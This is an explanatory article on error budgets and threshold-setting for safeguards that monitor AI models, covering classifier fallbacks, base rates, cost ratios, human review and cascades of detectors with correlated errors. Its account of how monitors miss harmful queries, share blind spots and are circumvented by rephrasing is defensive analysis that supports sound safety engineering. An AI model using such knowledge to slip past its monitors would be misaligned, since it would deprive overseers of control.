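# Error budgets for safety interventions triggered by an imperfect detector

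## Detectors, interventions and the errors they make

Many safeguards around AI systems work in two steps. First, a detector scores each query or action for harm. The detector may be a classifier, a second language model, a person, or a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations). If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes by blocking the request, sending it to a weaker model, changing the model's activations or calling in a human reviewer. Interventions always have drawbacks, so operators do not apply them to all traffic. Detectors also make mistakes, so some harmless requests trigger an intervention and some harmful ones get through. An error budget sets in advance how many errors of a given kind a system may make over a specified number of cases or period of time.

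The most familiar example is a chatbot that passes certain questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company runs classifiers on every request to its language models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and on everything else the models read, including files and web search results. Asking Opus 5 for help with penetration testing, a trial attack on a computer system to find its weak points, may trigger the cybersecurity classifier. If it does, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. This kind of intervention is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes an intentionally broad fallback for a stronger model.

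A consultant testing a client's network and a thief planning to steal from it can type the same request. Anthropic lets some organisations with a defensive purpose apply for looser checks, but for most traffic the detector has little information beyond the text, so it will sometimes flag the consultant or miss the thief.

### Four outcomes and five ratios

A query is either harmful or benign, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A harmful query counts as a true positive if it is flagged and a false negative, or miss, if it is not. A benign query counts as a false positive, or false alarm, if it is flagged and a true negative if it is not. True negatives are by far the most common outcome when harmful queries are rare. The usual measures of a detector's performance are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

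| Measure | Counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful queries | all queries |
| Recall | flagged harmful queries | all harmful queries |
| False positive rate | flagged benign queries | all benign queries |
| Precision | flagged harmful queries | all flagged queries |
| Flag rate | flagged queries | all queries |

Google, in its teaching pages for machine-learning developers, defines recall, false positive rate and precision in the same way. Recall concerns harmful queries alone and the false positive rate benign queries alone, so neither changes when harm becomes rarer. Precision and flag rate do change, because they mix the two groups:

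flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ flag rate

All of these quantities except the base rate also depend on the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between those points, and a good detector's curve bends away from it towards the corner where recall is 100% and the false positive rate is zero.

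Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful query scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Neither the curve nor the area depends on the base rate, and Google suggests plotting precision against recall instead when one class is much larger than the other. The area also averages over thresholds that would flag a third or a half of all users, which no operator of a safeguard on mostly benign traffic would choose. The relevant measure for such a safeguard is recall at the far left of the curve, where the false positive rate is 1% or less. The best threshold within that range depends on how harmful a missed detection is compared with a false alarm, and decision theory gives a rule for choosing it.

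### What an intervention costs

A fallback makes the system less useful to the user. A security professional who wanted the stronger model gets the weaker one, and Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. A fallback also adds delay because the system has to run the request again. For users who have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or pick another model.

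The detector runs on every request, so its computing cost grows with total traffic, while the cost of a second answer grows with the flag rate. Anthropic passes part of these costs on to users. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the user pays for the text already produced and, separately, for the fallback answer. Requests stopped before any output are free unless they fall under biology, the extraction of reasoning or the development of frontier language models. Anthropic charges for those to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that its false positive rates are lowest in those categories, as of September 2026.

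Human review is scarcer than computing. Google aims to give engineers who respond to alarms about failing services at most two incidents per shift of 8 to 12 hours, because with more they cannot investigate properly or learn from what went wrong. A content reviewer can handle far more cases than that, but false alarms take up as much of the reviewer's limited time as real ones.

Wrongly reporting a person to an employer or the police does the most serious harm, because it can't be undone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how easily this happens at scale. In one example, a system checks each resident of a city against 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and reports anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person would almost never match 15 indicators named in advance, but has a 0.0226% chance of matching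 at least 15 of the 1,000, which means about 226 false reports in a city of a million innocent people.

### The error budget

The term "error budget" comes from site reliability engineering, which Google developed to keep its online services running. Developers wanted to release new features quickly, while the engineers responsible for stability wanted to avoid the outages that changes cause. Google's *Introduction* to the practice argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users cannot tell a service that always works from one that works 99.999% of the time, because their own wifi and internet provider fail much more often. The business picks a target, and the error budget is one minus that target. A service that aims for 99.99% availability has an error budget of 0.01%, which its developers may use for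 any risk they like.

In Google's *Embracing Risk*, managers set a reliability target for the quarter, a monitoring system measures what the service achieved, and the difference is the remaining error budget. A service with 2.5 million requests in a day and a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them. If the target is 99.999% for the quarter and one fault makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail, the fault uses a fifth of the budget. When the budget runs out, releases stop for a time while engineers work on stability. Google also treats the target as a ceiling, because reliability beyond it wastes effort and opportunities. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, so a system well inside its false-alarm budget could lower its threshold and catch more harm.

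A safeguard needs more than one error budget because a detector of fixed quality can miss fewer malicious queries only by flagging more benign ones. A web service, by contrast, can reduce failed requests without causing an opposite kind of failure. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which studies language models that screen queries, therefore uses two measures, "risk", the share of malicious queries that pass, and "utility", the share of benign queries that pass. A false-alarm budget limits how many benign queries trigger the intervention, and a miss budget limits how many harmful ones escape it. A review budget limits how many cases reach a person, which constrains the flag rate whether or not the flags are correct. A computing budget limits what the operator can run on all traffic and how often it can produce a second answer.

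Misses also vary more in severity than failed page loads do. Google makes a similar distinction for an address-book application. If profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, engineers fix the fault, but if one user's private contacts appear on another's screen, taking the whole service down is appropriate. For the worst harms, an operator may want to allow no misses, just as Google would allow no pacemaker failures. An imperfect detector can guarantee this only if it is set to flag everything.

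### A million queries

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.01%. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 95 harmful queries, misses 5 and flags 9,999 benign ones. Precision is 95 out of 10,094, about 0.9%, and the flag rate is just over 1%.

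The flags are still informative. A query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful before the detector runs, about 1 in 106 if it is flagged, and about 1 in 198,000 if it is not. Overall accuracy, the share of all queries classified correctly, is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anything would catch no harmful queries and still score 99.99%, higher than this detector's 99.0%.

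The system stays within a miss budget of ten per million queries but exceeds a false-alarm budget of one benign query in a thousand by a factor of ten. At five minutes each, people would need about 841 hours to read every flagged query, and fewer than eight of those hours would go to harmful queries. Even a detector that caught all 100 harmful queries would have a precision of only 1%. To make half the flags correct at the present recall, the operator would have to cut false alarms from 9,999 to 95, a false positive rate slightly below 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, precision reaches one half only when the false positive rate falls to about the base rate.

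A false positive rate of 1% is realistic for current research detectors. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the detector HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of benign prompts, averaged over seven standard test sets, depending on which language model it was reading. It flagged none of the programming and school-mathematics prompts but 3% to 6% of those in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. False positive rates can be higher for subjects close to harmful ones. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that its detector, paired with the model Qwen3-8B, flagged 12.1% of benign security prompts, 4.5% of medical ones and 0.5% of legal ones. The 9,999 false alarms in the example would probably fall disproportionately on people with legitimate work in a few fields. A budget set for the average user could leave those people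 with a nearly unusable service.

### The base-rate fallacy

In the example, the detector's recall is 95%, but a flagged query has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. Recall is the probability of a flag given harm, while precision is the probability of harm given a flag, and calculating one from the other requires the base rate. Reading 95% recall as a 95% chance that a flagged query is harmful ignores the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

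Trained people easily make this mistake. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe a 1978 experiment that asked physicians how likely a person with a positive test result was to have a disease, given that it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Only 18% correctly answered about 2%, while 45% answered 95%, having subtracted the false positive rate from 100%. When researchers at Harvard Medical School asked the question again in 2014, 14 of 61 doctors, hospital staff and students got it right, and 95% was still the most common answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Clinicians also mistake recall itself for precision, according to earlier research cited in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*.

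The wording of the problem strongly affects how many people solve it. In a later study that used counts of people instead of percentages, 72% of participants answered correctly, though Johnson and Tubau also cite experiments where counts raised success only to around 50%. Counts show which group is part of which and leave less arithmetic to do, which is a good reason to think about a detector in terms of a million queries instead of four percentages.

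The classic statement of the fallacy in computing is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which concerns software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore two in 100,000. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false positive rate but 70% recall, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system's performance more than the ability to recognise intrusions does, and that engineers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect.

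Axelsson acknowledged that the site's figures were assumptions, but when he compared them with published test results, several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the requirement. He also worried about the lone security officer who receives the alarms. He expected the officer to ignore all of them once most had proved false, even with time to check each one. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

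The same arithmetic applies to detectors that monitor AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was 60% on a test set where 8.1% of cases were harmful, a base rate the paper describes as realistic. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be 0.17%, meaning roughly one alert in 590 would be correct.

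Whether an operator can accept such a figure depends on what the alert triggers. In the million-query example, a fallback would send 9,999 harmless queries to a somewhat weaker model, which many users would tolerate. If the operator instead reported every flagged query to the police, the same detector at the same threshold would lead to 9,999 false accusations while catching 95 harmful queries.

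## Where decision theory puts the threshold

The rule for choosing a threshold comes from weighing the expected cost of intervening against the expected benefit. Take one query that has probability p of being harmful. Let C be the cost of intervening if the query is benign, and B the net harm averted by intervening if it is harmful. An intervention then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when

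p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + B).

If stopping a harmful answer is worth 99 times as much as sparing a benign user the interruption, the operator should intervene whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. Only the ratio of these two values matters, so they can be in any common unit.

Doctors have had this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which is the same formula with H, the net harm of treating a healthy person, in place of C. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for machine classifiers and pointed out that the best action is often not the one that fits the more likely explanation. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment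 that is probably legitimate.

A second form of the rule isolates what the detector has to contribute. The likelihood ratio of a score is the probability that a harmful query would get that score, divided by the probability that a benign one would. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after seeing the score equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The operator should therefore intervene when

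likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (C ÷ B).

The base rate appears here but not in the first form, where p already includes it. The likelihood ratio at a given score is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. When harm is rare and B is only moderately larger than C, the required slope is steep, so the best threshold is at the far left of the curve.

Whether to lower a threshold depends on how many false alarms the change adds for each extra detection. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) considers a radiologist who orders further tests when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This threshold finds 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering it to 2% raises those figures to 95% and 50%. If 100 of 2,000 women have cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and alarms 570 more healthy women,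 or 38 for each extra cancer. It is the better choice only if the benefit of finding a cancer outweighs the harm of 38 false alarms. The average over all women flagged at the lower threshold is 10 false alarms per cancer, which would make the change look much less harmful than it is.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A widely used loan dataset assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for a repaid loan, although a repaid loan earns the bank 1. This mistake does not change the best lending threshold, which depends only on the difference between lending and refusing. The bank should still refuse when the chance of default is above one in six. But the totals are wrong, and an operator needs correct totals to judge whether a safeguard is worth running. Counting a refused user's loss twice, once as harm done and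 once as value forgone, would be worse because it doubles C and so nearly doubles the threshold.

### Interventions that only partly work

B depends on how much harm the intervention prevents, which can be much less than the harm that the query threatens. Suppose a harmful answer would do harm L, and the intervention prevents a fraction e of it but causes a loss C whoever sent the query. Then B = eL − C, and the threshold becomes C ÷ (eL). Djulbegovic and colleagues reach the same expression for drugs, with the relative reduction in risk as e. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) also extends the original rule to treatments that sometimes fail.

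If L is 1,000 times C, a fully effective block is justified when the probability is above 0.1%. A block that prevents a tenth of the harm is justified only above 1%, and one that prevents less than a thousandth is never justified. Safeguards on AI models can easily lose effectiveness because a weaker model may still give a malicious user part of what the stronger one would have given. A blocked user can also rephrase the request or try another company's model.

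An operator with several interventions needs several thresholds, as Swets and colleagues note for graded medical actions. Suppose a fallback does 1 unit of harm if the user is benign and averts 600 if not, while a block does 5 and averts 1,000. The fallback beats doing nothing above a probability of 1 in 601, about 0.17%. Moving from the fallback to the block does 4 more units of harm and averts 400 more, so the block is better above 4 in 404, about 1%. Comparing the block with doing nothing would put its threshold at about 0.5%, which is too low when the fallback is available.

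### When blocking nearly everything is rational

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the two forms of the rule give these thresholds:

| B ÷ C | Intervene above this probability of harm | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

If B is 1,000 times C, blocking is justified only when a harmful query is at least about ten times as likely as a benign one to produce the score. If B is 10,000 times C, blocking and allowing are about equally good when the detector has no information about the query. If B is 100,000 times C, the operator should block every query unless the evidence lowers the probability of harm to a tenth of the base rate or less.

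How much traffic that means blocking depends on how reliably the detector can rule out harm. In the earlier million-query example, the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so a query it does not flag is about 20 times less likely to be harmful than an unscreened one. Even at B = 100,000C, the operator should let the unflagged queries through, because the five misses do as much damage as 500,000 false alarms, while blocking the rest of the traffic would add almost 990,000 false alarms. If recall fell to 80%, the 20 misses would do as much damage as two million false alarms, and blocking everything would be the better policy. The two policies break even at a recall of about 90%. When the potential harms are extreme, keeping the service open is therefore rational only if the detector has high recall.

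These calculations assume that each false alarm does the same harm regardless of how many there are. That is probably untrue when a service blocks everyone, because it loses all its users and may send the malicious ones elsewhere. Both effects raise the ratio of B to C at which closing the service makes sense.

### A budget instead of a price

The other way to set a threshold is to fix the number of errors of one kind and minimise the other. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proposed this for scientific tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on knowing whether any single hypothesis was true. For a safeguard, this means capping the false positive rate and maximising recall under that cap.

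By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule under a cap on the false positive rate is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector uses its entire false-alarm budget by flagging every query with a ratio above 10. To flag any other query, the operator must first stop flagging some of these. Releasing enough of them to lower the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point reduces recall by more than one point. Using that tenth of a point to flag less suspicious queries recovers at most one point, so any such swap lowers recall overall.

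A budget and a pair of costs both lead to a likelihood-ratio threshold, so every budget implies a cost ratio. The implied B ÷ C is (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate, divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. An operator can also estimate it by comparing nearby thresholds. For example, in a million queries with 100 harmful ones, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% might catch three more harmful queries and add 5,000 false alarms, and raising it again to 2% might catch two more and add another 10,000. An operator who stops at 1% has accepted about 1,700 false alarms per extra catch but refused 5,000, so the implied B is between about 1,700 and 5,000 times C.

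The implied ratio of B to C changes with the base rate, even under a fixed budget. If one query in a million were harmful instead of one in 10,000, stopping at the same 1% would imply that B is between about 170,000 and 500,000 times C. A uniform 1% cap for cybersecurity and biology would therefore imply different values for a miss in the two fields unless their base rates and detectors matched.

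A budget may also limit interventions instead of false alarms. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) considers a workforce that can handle only K cases, where the best policy is to give it the K most suspicious. If traffic doubles and K stays the same, the threshold has to rise. The operator then behaves as if misses had become less serious, although only the amount of traffic has changed.

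### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

So far the operator has had to choose between intervening and doing nothing. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, added the option of rejecting a case, which means declining to decide. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimal rule, which is to reject a case when the probability that the machine's best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection. The loss from a wrong answer is set at 1.

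In a safeguard, rejection usually means escalation to a person. Suppose a review carries a loss of R and, generously, that the reviewer is always right. Letting a query through has an expected loss of p × B, and intervening at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Review has the lowest expected loss when p lies between R ÷ B and 1 − R ÷ C. If B is 1,000 times C and R is a fifth of C, the operator should escalate everything between 0.02% and 80%. Without a reviewer, the same operator would block everything above 0.1%. When R is small, review therefore spares many benign users a block, but it also draws in queries that would otherwise have passed untouched. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has the same structure, with one probability above which a doctor should test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

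Chow's rule and Elkan's are closely related. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that training one cost-sensitive detector for each class, and rejecting any case that none of them accepts, reproduces Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's fixed penalty per rejection with two kinds of budget, a cap on the error rate among the cases the machine decides and a minimum share of cases it must decide. It proves that all three have the same form of solution, which is to decide when the expected error is below a threshold, reject when it is above, and randomise at the threshold if necessary.

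### How the miss budget shrinks as stakes grow

A fixed miss rate becomes intolerable if the loss from each miss keeps growing. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, works out how fast the detector must improve. The paper models a specialised system that can either act on a task or escalate it. Acting on a task within its competence gains g, escalating any task costs h, and acting on a dangerous task outside its competence loses L. Compared with escalating everything, the detector is sure to pay for itself if

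safe share × (1 − false positive rate) × (g + h) > dangerous share × miss rate × (L − h) + running cost,

where the safe share is the lowest that the operator expects and the dangerous share the highest. Solving for the miss rate shows that the tolerable rate falls in proportion to 1 ÷ L. If g and h are both 1, at most one task in 10,000 is dangerous, and false alarms and running costs are negligible, the detector may miss 2% of dangerous tasks when L is a million. When L is a hundred million it may miss only 0.02%.

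Qian argues that such improvement is practical because the resources needed to run the detector grow only with the logarithm of L. The argument relies on the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which concerns choosing between two hypotheses using repeated independent observations. At a fixed false positive rate, each additional observation eventually cuts the miss rate by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is ten, two more observations are enough to offset a hundredfold rise in the stakes.

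The weak point is the assumption that detectors err independently. An operator can only run more detectors on the same text, and those detectors may share blind spots. Qian's "coupling lemma" covers the extreme case. If a safe and a dangerous group look identical in the version of the input that a detector receives, it must let through the same share of both. For example, a detector that reads only the request cannot distinguish a security consultant from a thief who types the same words, however much computing the operator buys. With the numbers above, once L exceeds about 20,000, the best worst-case policy is to escalate all such lookalikes. This is the same C ÷ (C + B) rule, with C equal to g + h and B equal to L − h. Telling the two groups apart requires information from outside the request, such as a verified identity, so Qian's favourable result requires the detector to be outside the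 blind spot.

Training also requires far more resources than running the detector. The number of labelled dangerous examples needed to certify the lower miss rate grows slightly faster than L if some available detector misses none of them, and roughly with the square of L otherwise. Qian observes that a system that works well stops producing such examples, so they have to come from history, simulation or other people's failures.

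The model needs only an upper limit on how common dangerous tasks are. If the true share is ten times that limit, the calculated miss budget is ten times too generous. The model also treats periods as independent, so it leaves out cases where many people copy a successful attack within a day. The paper has no measurements from a deployed system, and its worked example is the design of a protocol for autonomous agents. The inverse relation between stakes and tolerable misses follows from simple accounting and should hold widely, but the logarithmic cost is better read as a best case. Qian's alternative is to limit L directly, for instance by capping what an agent can spend, after which a fixed miss rate can be good enough.

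### Losses that resist a price

Many people would object that a catastrophe can't be meaningfully measured in units of user annoyance. Treating B as infinite doesn't help, because the threshold then falls to zero and the operator must block everything. Averages can also mislead when a single loss is unrecoverable. Qian shows that if losses multiply and one miss can destroy nearly everything, the expected long-run growth rate falls without limit, regardless of other gains. A budget seems to avoid the problem, and Franc and colleagues give losses in different physical units as a reason for using one.

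The usual reply is that the budget still implies a relative weight for missed detections and false alarms, even if nobody states it. An operator who caps false alarms at 1% when 2% would catch more has decided that the extra catches are not worth the extra interruptions. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Southern California, points out that in screening air passengers and compiling no-fly lists, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so someone must set a threshold and accept a tradeoff.

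This reply is correct about what operators do, but it does not show that the implied B ÷ C is right or that anyone chose it. Neyman and Pearson thought mathematics could not settle whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that the answer depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethical views, and that the balance "must be left to the investigator". The implied B ÷ C is also uncertain whenever the base rate is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about values in science, argue that deciding how far values should move a threshold requires information on base rates. If an operator knows only that the share of harmful queries is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the implied B ÷ C is uncertain by a factor of 100.

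A budget is still more practical, because an operator can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic and outsiders can check the figure, while nobody can measure the harm of a catastrophe that did not happen. The implied ratio is most useful as a check on the budget. People who cannot quantify that harm may still be able to say whether they would interrupt 5,000 more users to stop one more harmful request. If the budget implies a trade-off they cannot defend, it needs changing.

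### From scores to probabilities

The C ÷ (C + B) rule requires a probability, but many detectors produce only a score. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that one in a thousand queries scored at 0.1% is harmful. A detector can rank queries well without being calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple type that treats each feature of the input as independent evidence, tend to order cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such a detector, he recommends experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

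Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, so it caps the rejection rates instead and chooses thresholds from the ROC curve. Budgets generally don't require accurate probabilities. If a detector ranks queries well, the operator can raise the threshold until false alarms fit the budget.

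Even a calibrated detector gives wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. Developers often train on data with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains, because harmful examples would otherwise be too few to learn from. Elkan proved a formula for the correction, which is simplest in odds:

new odds of harm = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate).

Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the detector gives a query a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real queries is harmful, the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. The operator can apply the same correction to the threshold instead. If B is 1,000 times C, the true threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a raw score of about 0.91, and if B is 100,000 times C, the raw score is about 0.09.

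Some developers instead rebalance the training data to reflect how bad each kind of error is. Under Elkan's formula, they would keep one benign example in 999 to make a classifier's default threshold of 50% equivalent to a true threshold of 0.1%. Elkan advises against this for the standard methods he examined, because rebalancing has little useful effect on them. He recommends training on the data as given, then applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

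The correction for base rates is exact only if harmful and benign queries each look as they did in training. Attackers change the harmful queries when they learn to rephrase their requests, and a new group of users can change the benign ones. Because benign prompts about security can cause far more false alarms than benign prompts about law, an influx of security professionals could raise the false positive rate even if the share of harmful queries stayed the same. Correcting for the base rate would not fix the detector's probabilities in that case, so the operator would have to recalibrate it on the new traffic.

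## How errors and costs combine across stages and over time

In the million-query example, the detector flags 95 of the 100 harmful queries, but also 9,999 benign ones. An operator can send the flagged queries to a slower, more accurate detector and intervene only if that one flags them too. This setup, called a cascade, removes most of the false alarms but misses a few more harmful queries.

### Two detectors in sequence

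Cascades entered machine learning through face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a system that examines an image one small window at a time. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, so fully analyzing every window would have wasted almost all of the computation. The first stage computed only two simple patterns of light and dark. With its threshold set low enough to keep every face in a validation set, it still discarded 60% of the windows without faces. Later stages computed more patterns, and the system stopped processing a window as soon as it failed a stage. The system had 38 stages and over 6,000 patterns but computed an average of only ten patterns per window. Viola and Jones noted that an earlier face detector, by Rowley and colleagues, had already used a fast network to screen windows for a slower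 one.

In a later journal article, Viola and Jones gave the general formulas. For two stages they reduce to:

cascade recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall

cascade false positive rate = first-stage false positive rate × second-stage false positive rate

cost per case = first-stage cost + first-stage flag rate × second-stage cost

The second-stage rates here apply only to the cases the first stage passes on, and they can differ greatly from the rates on ordinary traffic.

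Suppose the second detector in the million-query example has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate on the escalated queries. It flags about 90 of the 95 harmful queries and about 100 of the 9,999 benign ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 47%, and the time people would need to read every flagged query falls from 841 hours to about 16. Misses rise from five to about ten, which just fits a budget of ten misses per million queries.

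If the first detector uses 1 unit of compute per query and the second uses 100, the cascade uses about 2 units per query, compared with 100 for running the second detector on every query. About 99% of the queries that reach the second detector are false alarms. When harm is rare, total compute therefore depends almost entirely on the first detector's false positive rate and hardly at all on the number of attackers.

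A cascade mainly saves computation. Viola and Jones compared a single classifier using 200 patterns with a cascade of ten classifiers using 20 each, and found that accuracy was about the same but the cascade was almost ten times faster. A cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage, because later stages don't process anything the first one missed.

### Errors that coincide

The 47% precision in the example is probably too high. Viola and Jones found that cases which pass an early stage are harder than typical ones, so later stages have higher false positive rates at a given recall. If a detector that uses little compute flags a benign query, such as a consultant's question about breaking into a network, a detector that uses more compute may well flag it too.

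Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same input. They apply it to attacks that get through, but it also holds for false alarms. If two detectors wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of benign queries, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both flag is

f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)).

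With both rates at 1% and no correlation, the joint rate is 0.01%, or 100 false alarms in the example. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.109%, or about 1,090 false alarms, and precision falls from 47% to about 8%. At a correlation of 0.3, there are about 3,070 false alarms and precision is 3%. The effect is so large because independent detectors would almost never make the same rare mistake, so even a slight tendency to share mistakes accounts for most of the joint errors.

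People who work separately often make correlated mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built and AI-tested software, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that independent teams of programmers made correlated errors, which Eckhardt and Lee explained by some inputs being hard for everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Choosing a better second detector could therefore make its mistakes more like those of a good first one.

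Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

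Neither panel was screening traffic for harm, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the correlations may not carry over to a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed did test safeguards, though on small, older models. They found that 71% of the correlation between most pairs disappeared once they accounted for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful answer. In Kohli's main test, how hard people found an item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, perhaps because models and people find different items hard. Detectors with different designs can still make the same mistakes, so an operator has to measure the correlation on the same queries that the two detectors will see.

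### Dividing a miss budget

When misses are few, the miss rates of the stages roughly add up. If each of two stages misses 5% of the cases that reach it, together they miss a little under 10%. Viola and Jones calculated that for a ten-stage cascade to reach 90% recall overall, each stage must keep 99% of the faces that reach it. But each stage can have a false positive rate as high as 30%, because all ten together pass only about six in a million non-faces.

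The two stages can split the miss budget unequally. Allowing more misses in the first stage reduces how often the more compute-intensive second detector runs, while allowing more in the second reduces false alarms. Suppose the first detector could reach 99% recall by accepting a 5% false positive rate. The second would then need only 91% recall to keep combined recall at 90%. Computation would rise from about 2 units per query to 6, because the second detector would have to check five times as many queries. The change would reduce false alarms only if the second detector's false positive rate fell below 0.2% at its new threshold.

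The costs from the previous section also give a threshold for escalation. Let R be the cost of running the second detector once, and let r and f be its recall and false positive rate on escalated queries. Compared with letting a query through, escalation averts an expected p × r × B of harm, adds (1 − p) × f × C in false alarms and always costs R. It is worthwhile when

p > (R + fC) ÷ (rB + fC).

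If B is 1,000 times C, R is a hundredth of C, and the second detector has the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate, the operator should escalate any query with more than about a 0.002% probability of harm. That is far below the 0.1% threshold for intervening without a second check. This difference is another reason to give most of the miss budget to the second stage.

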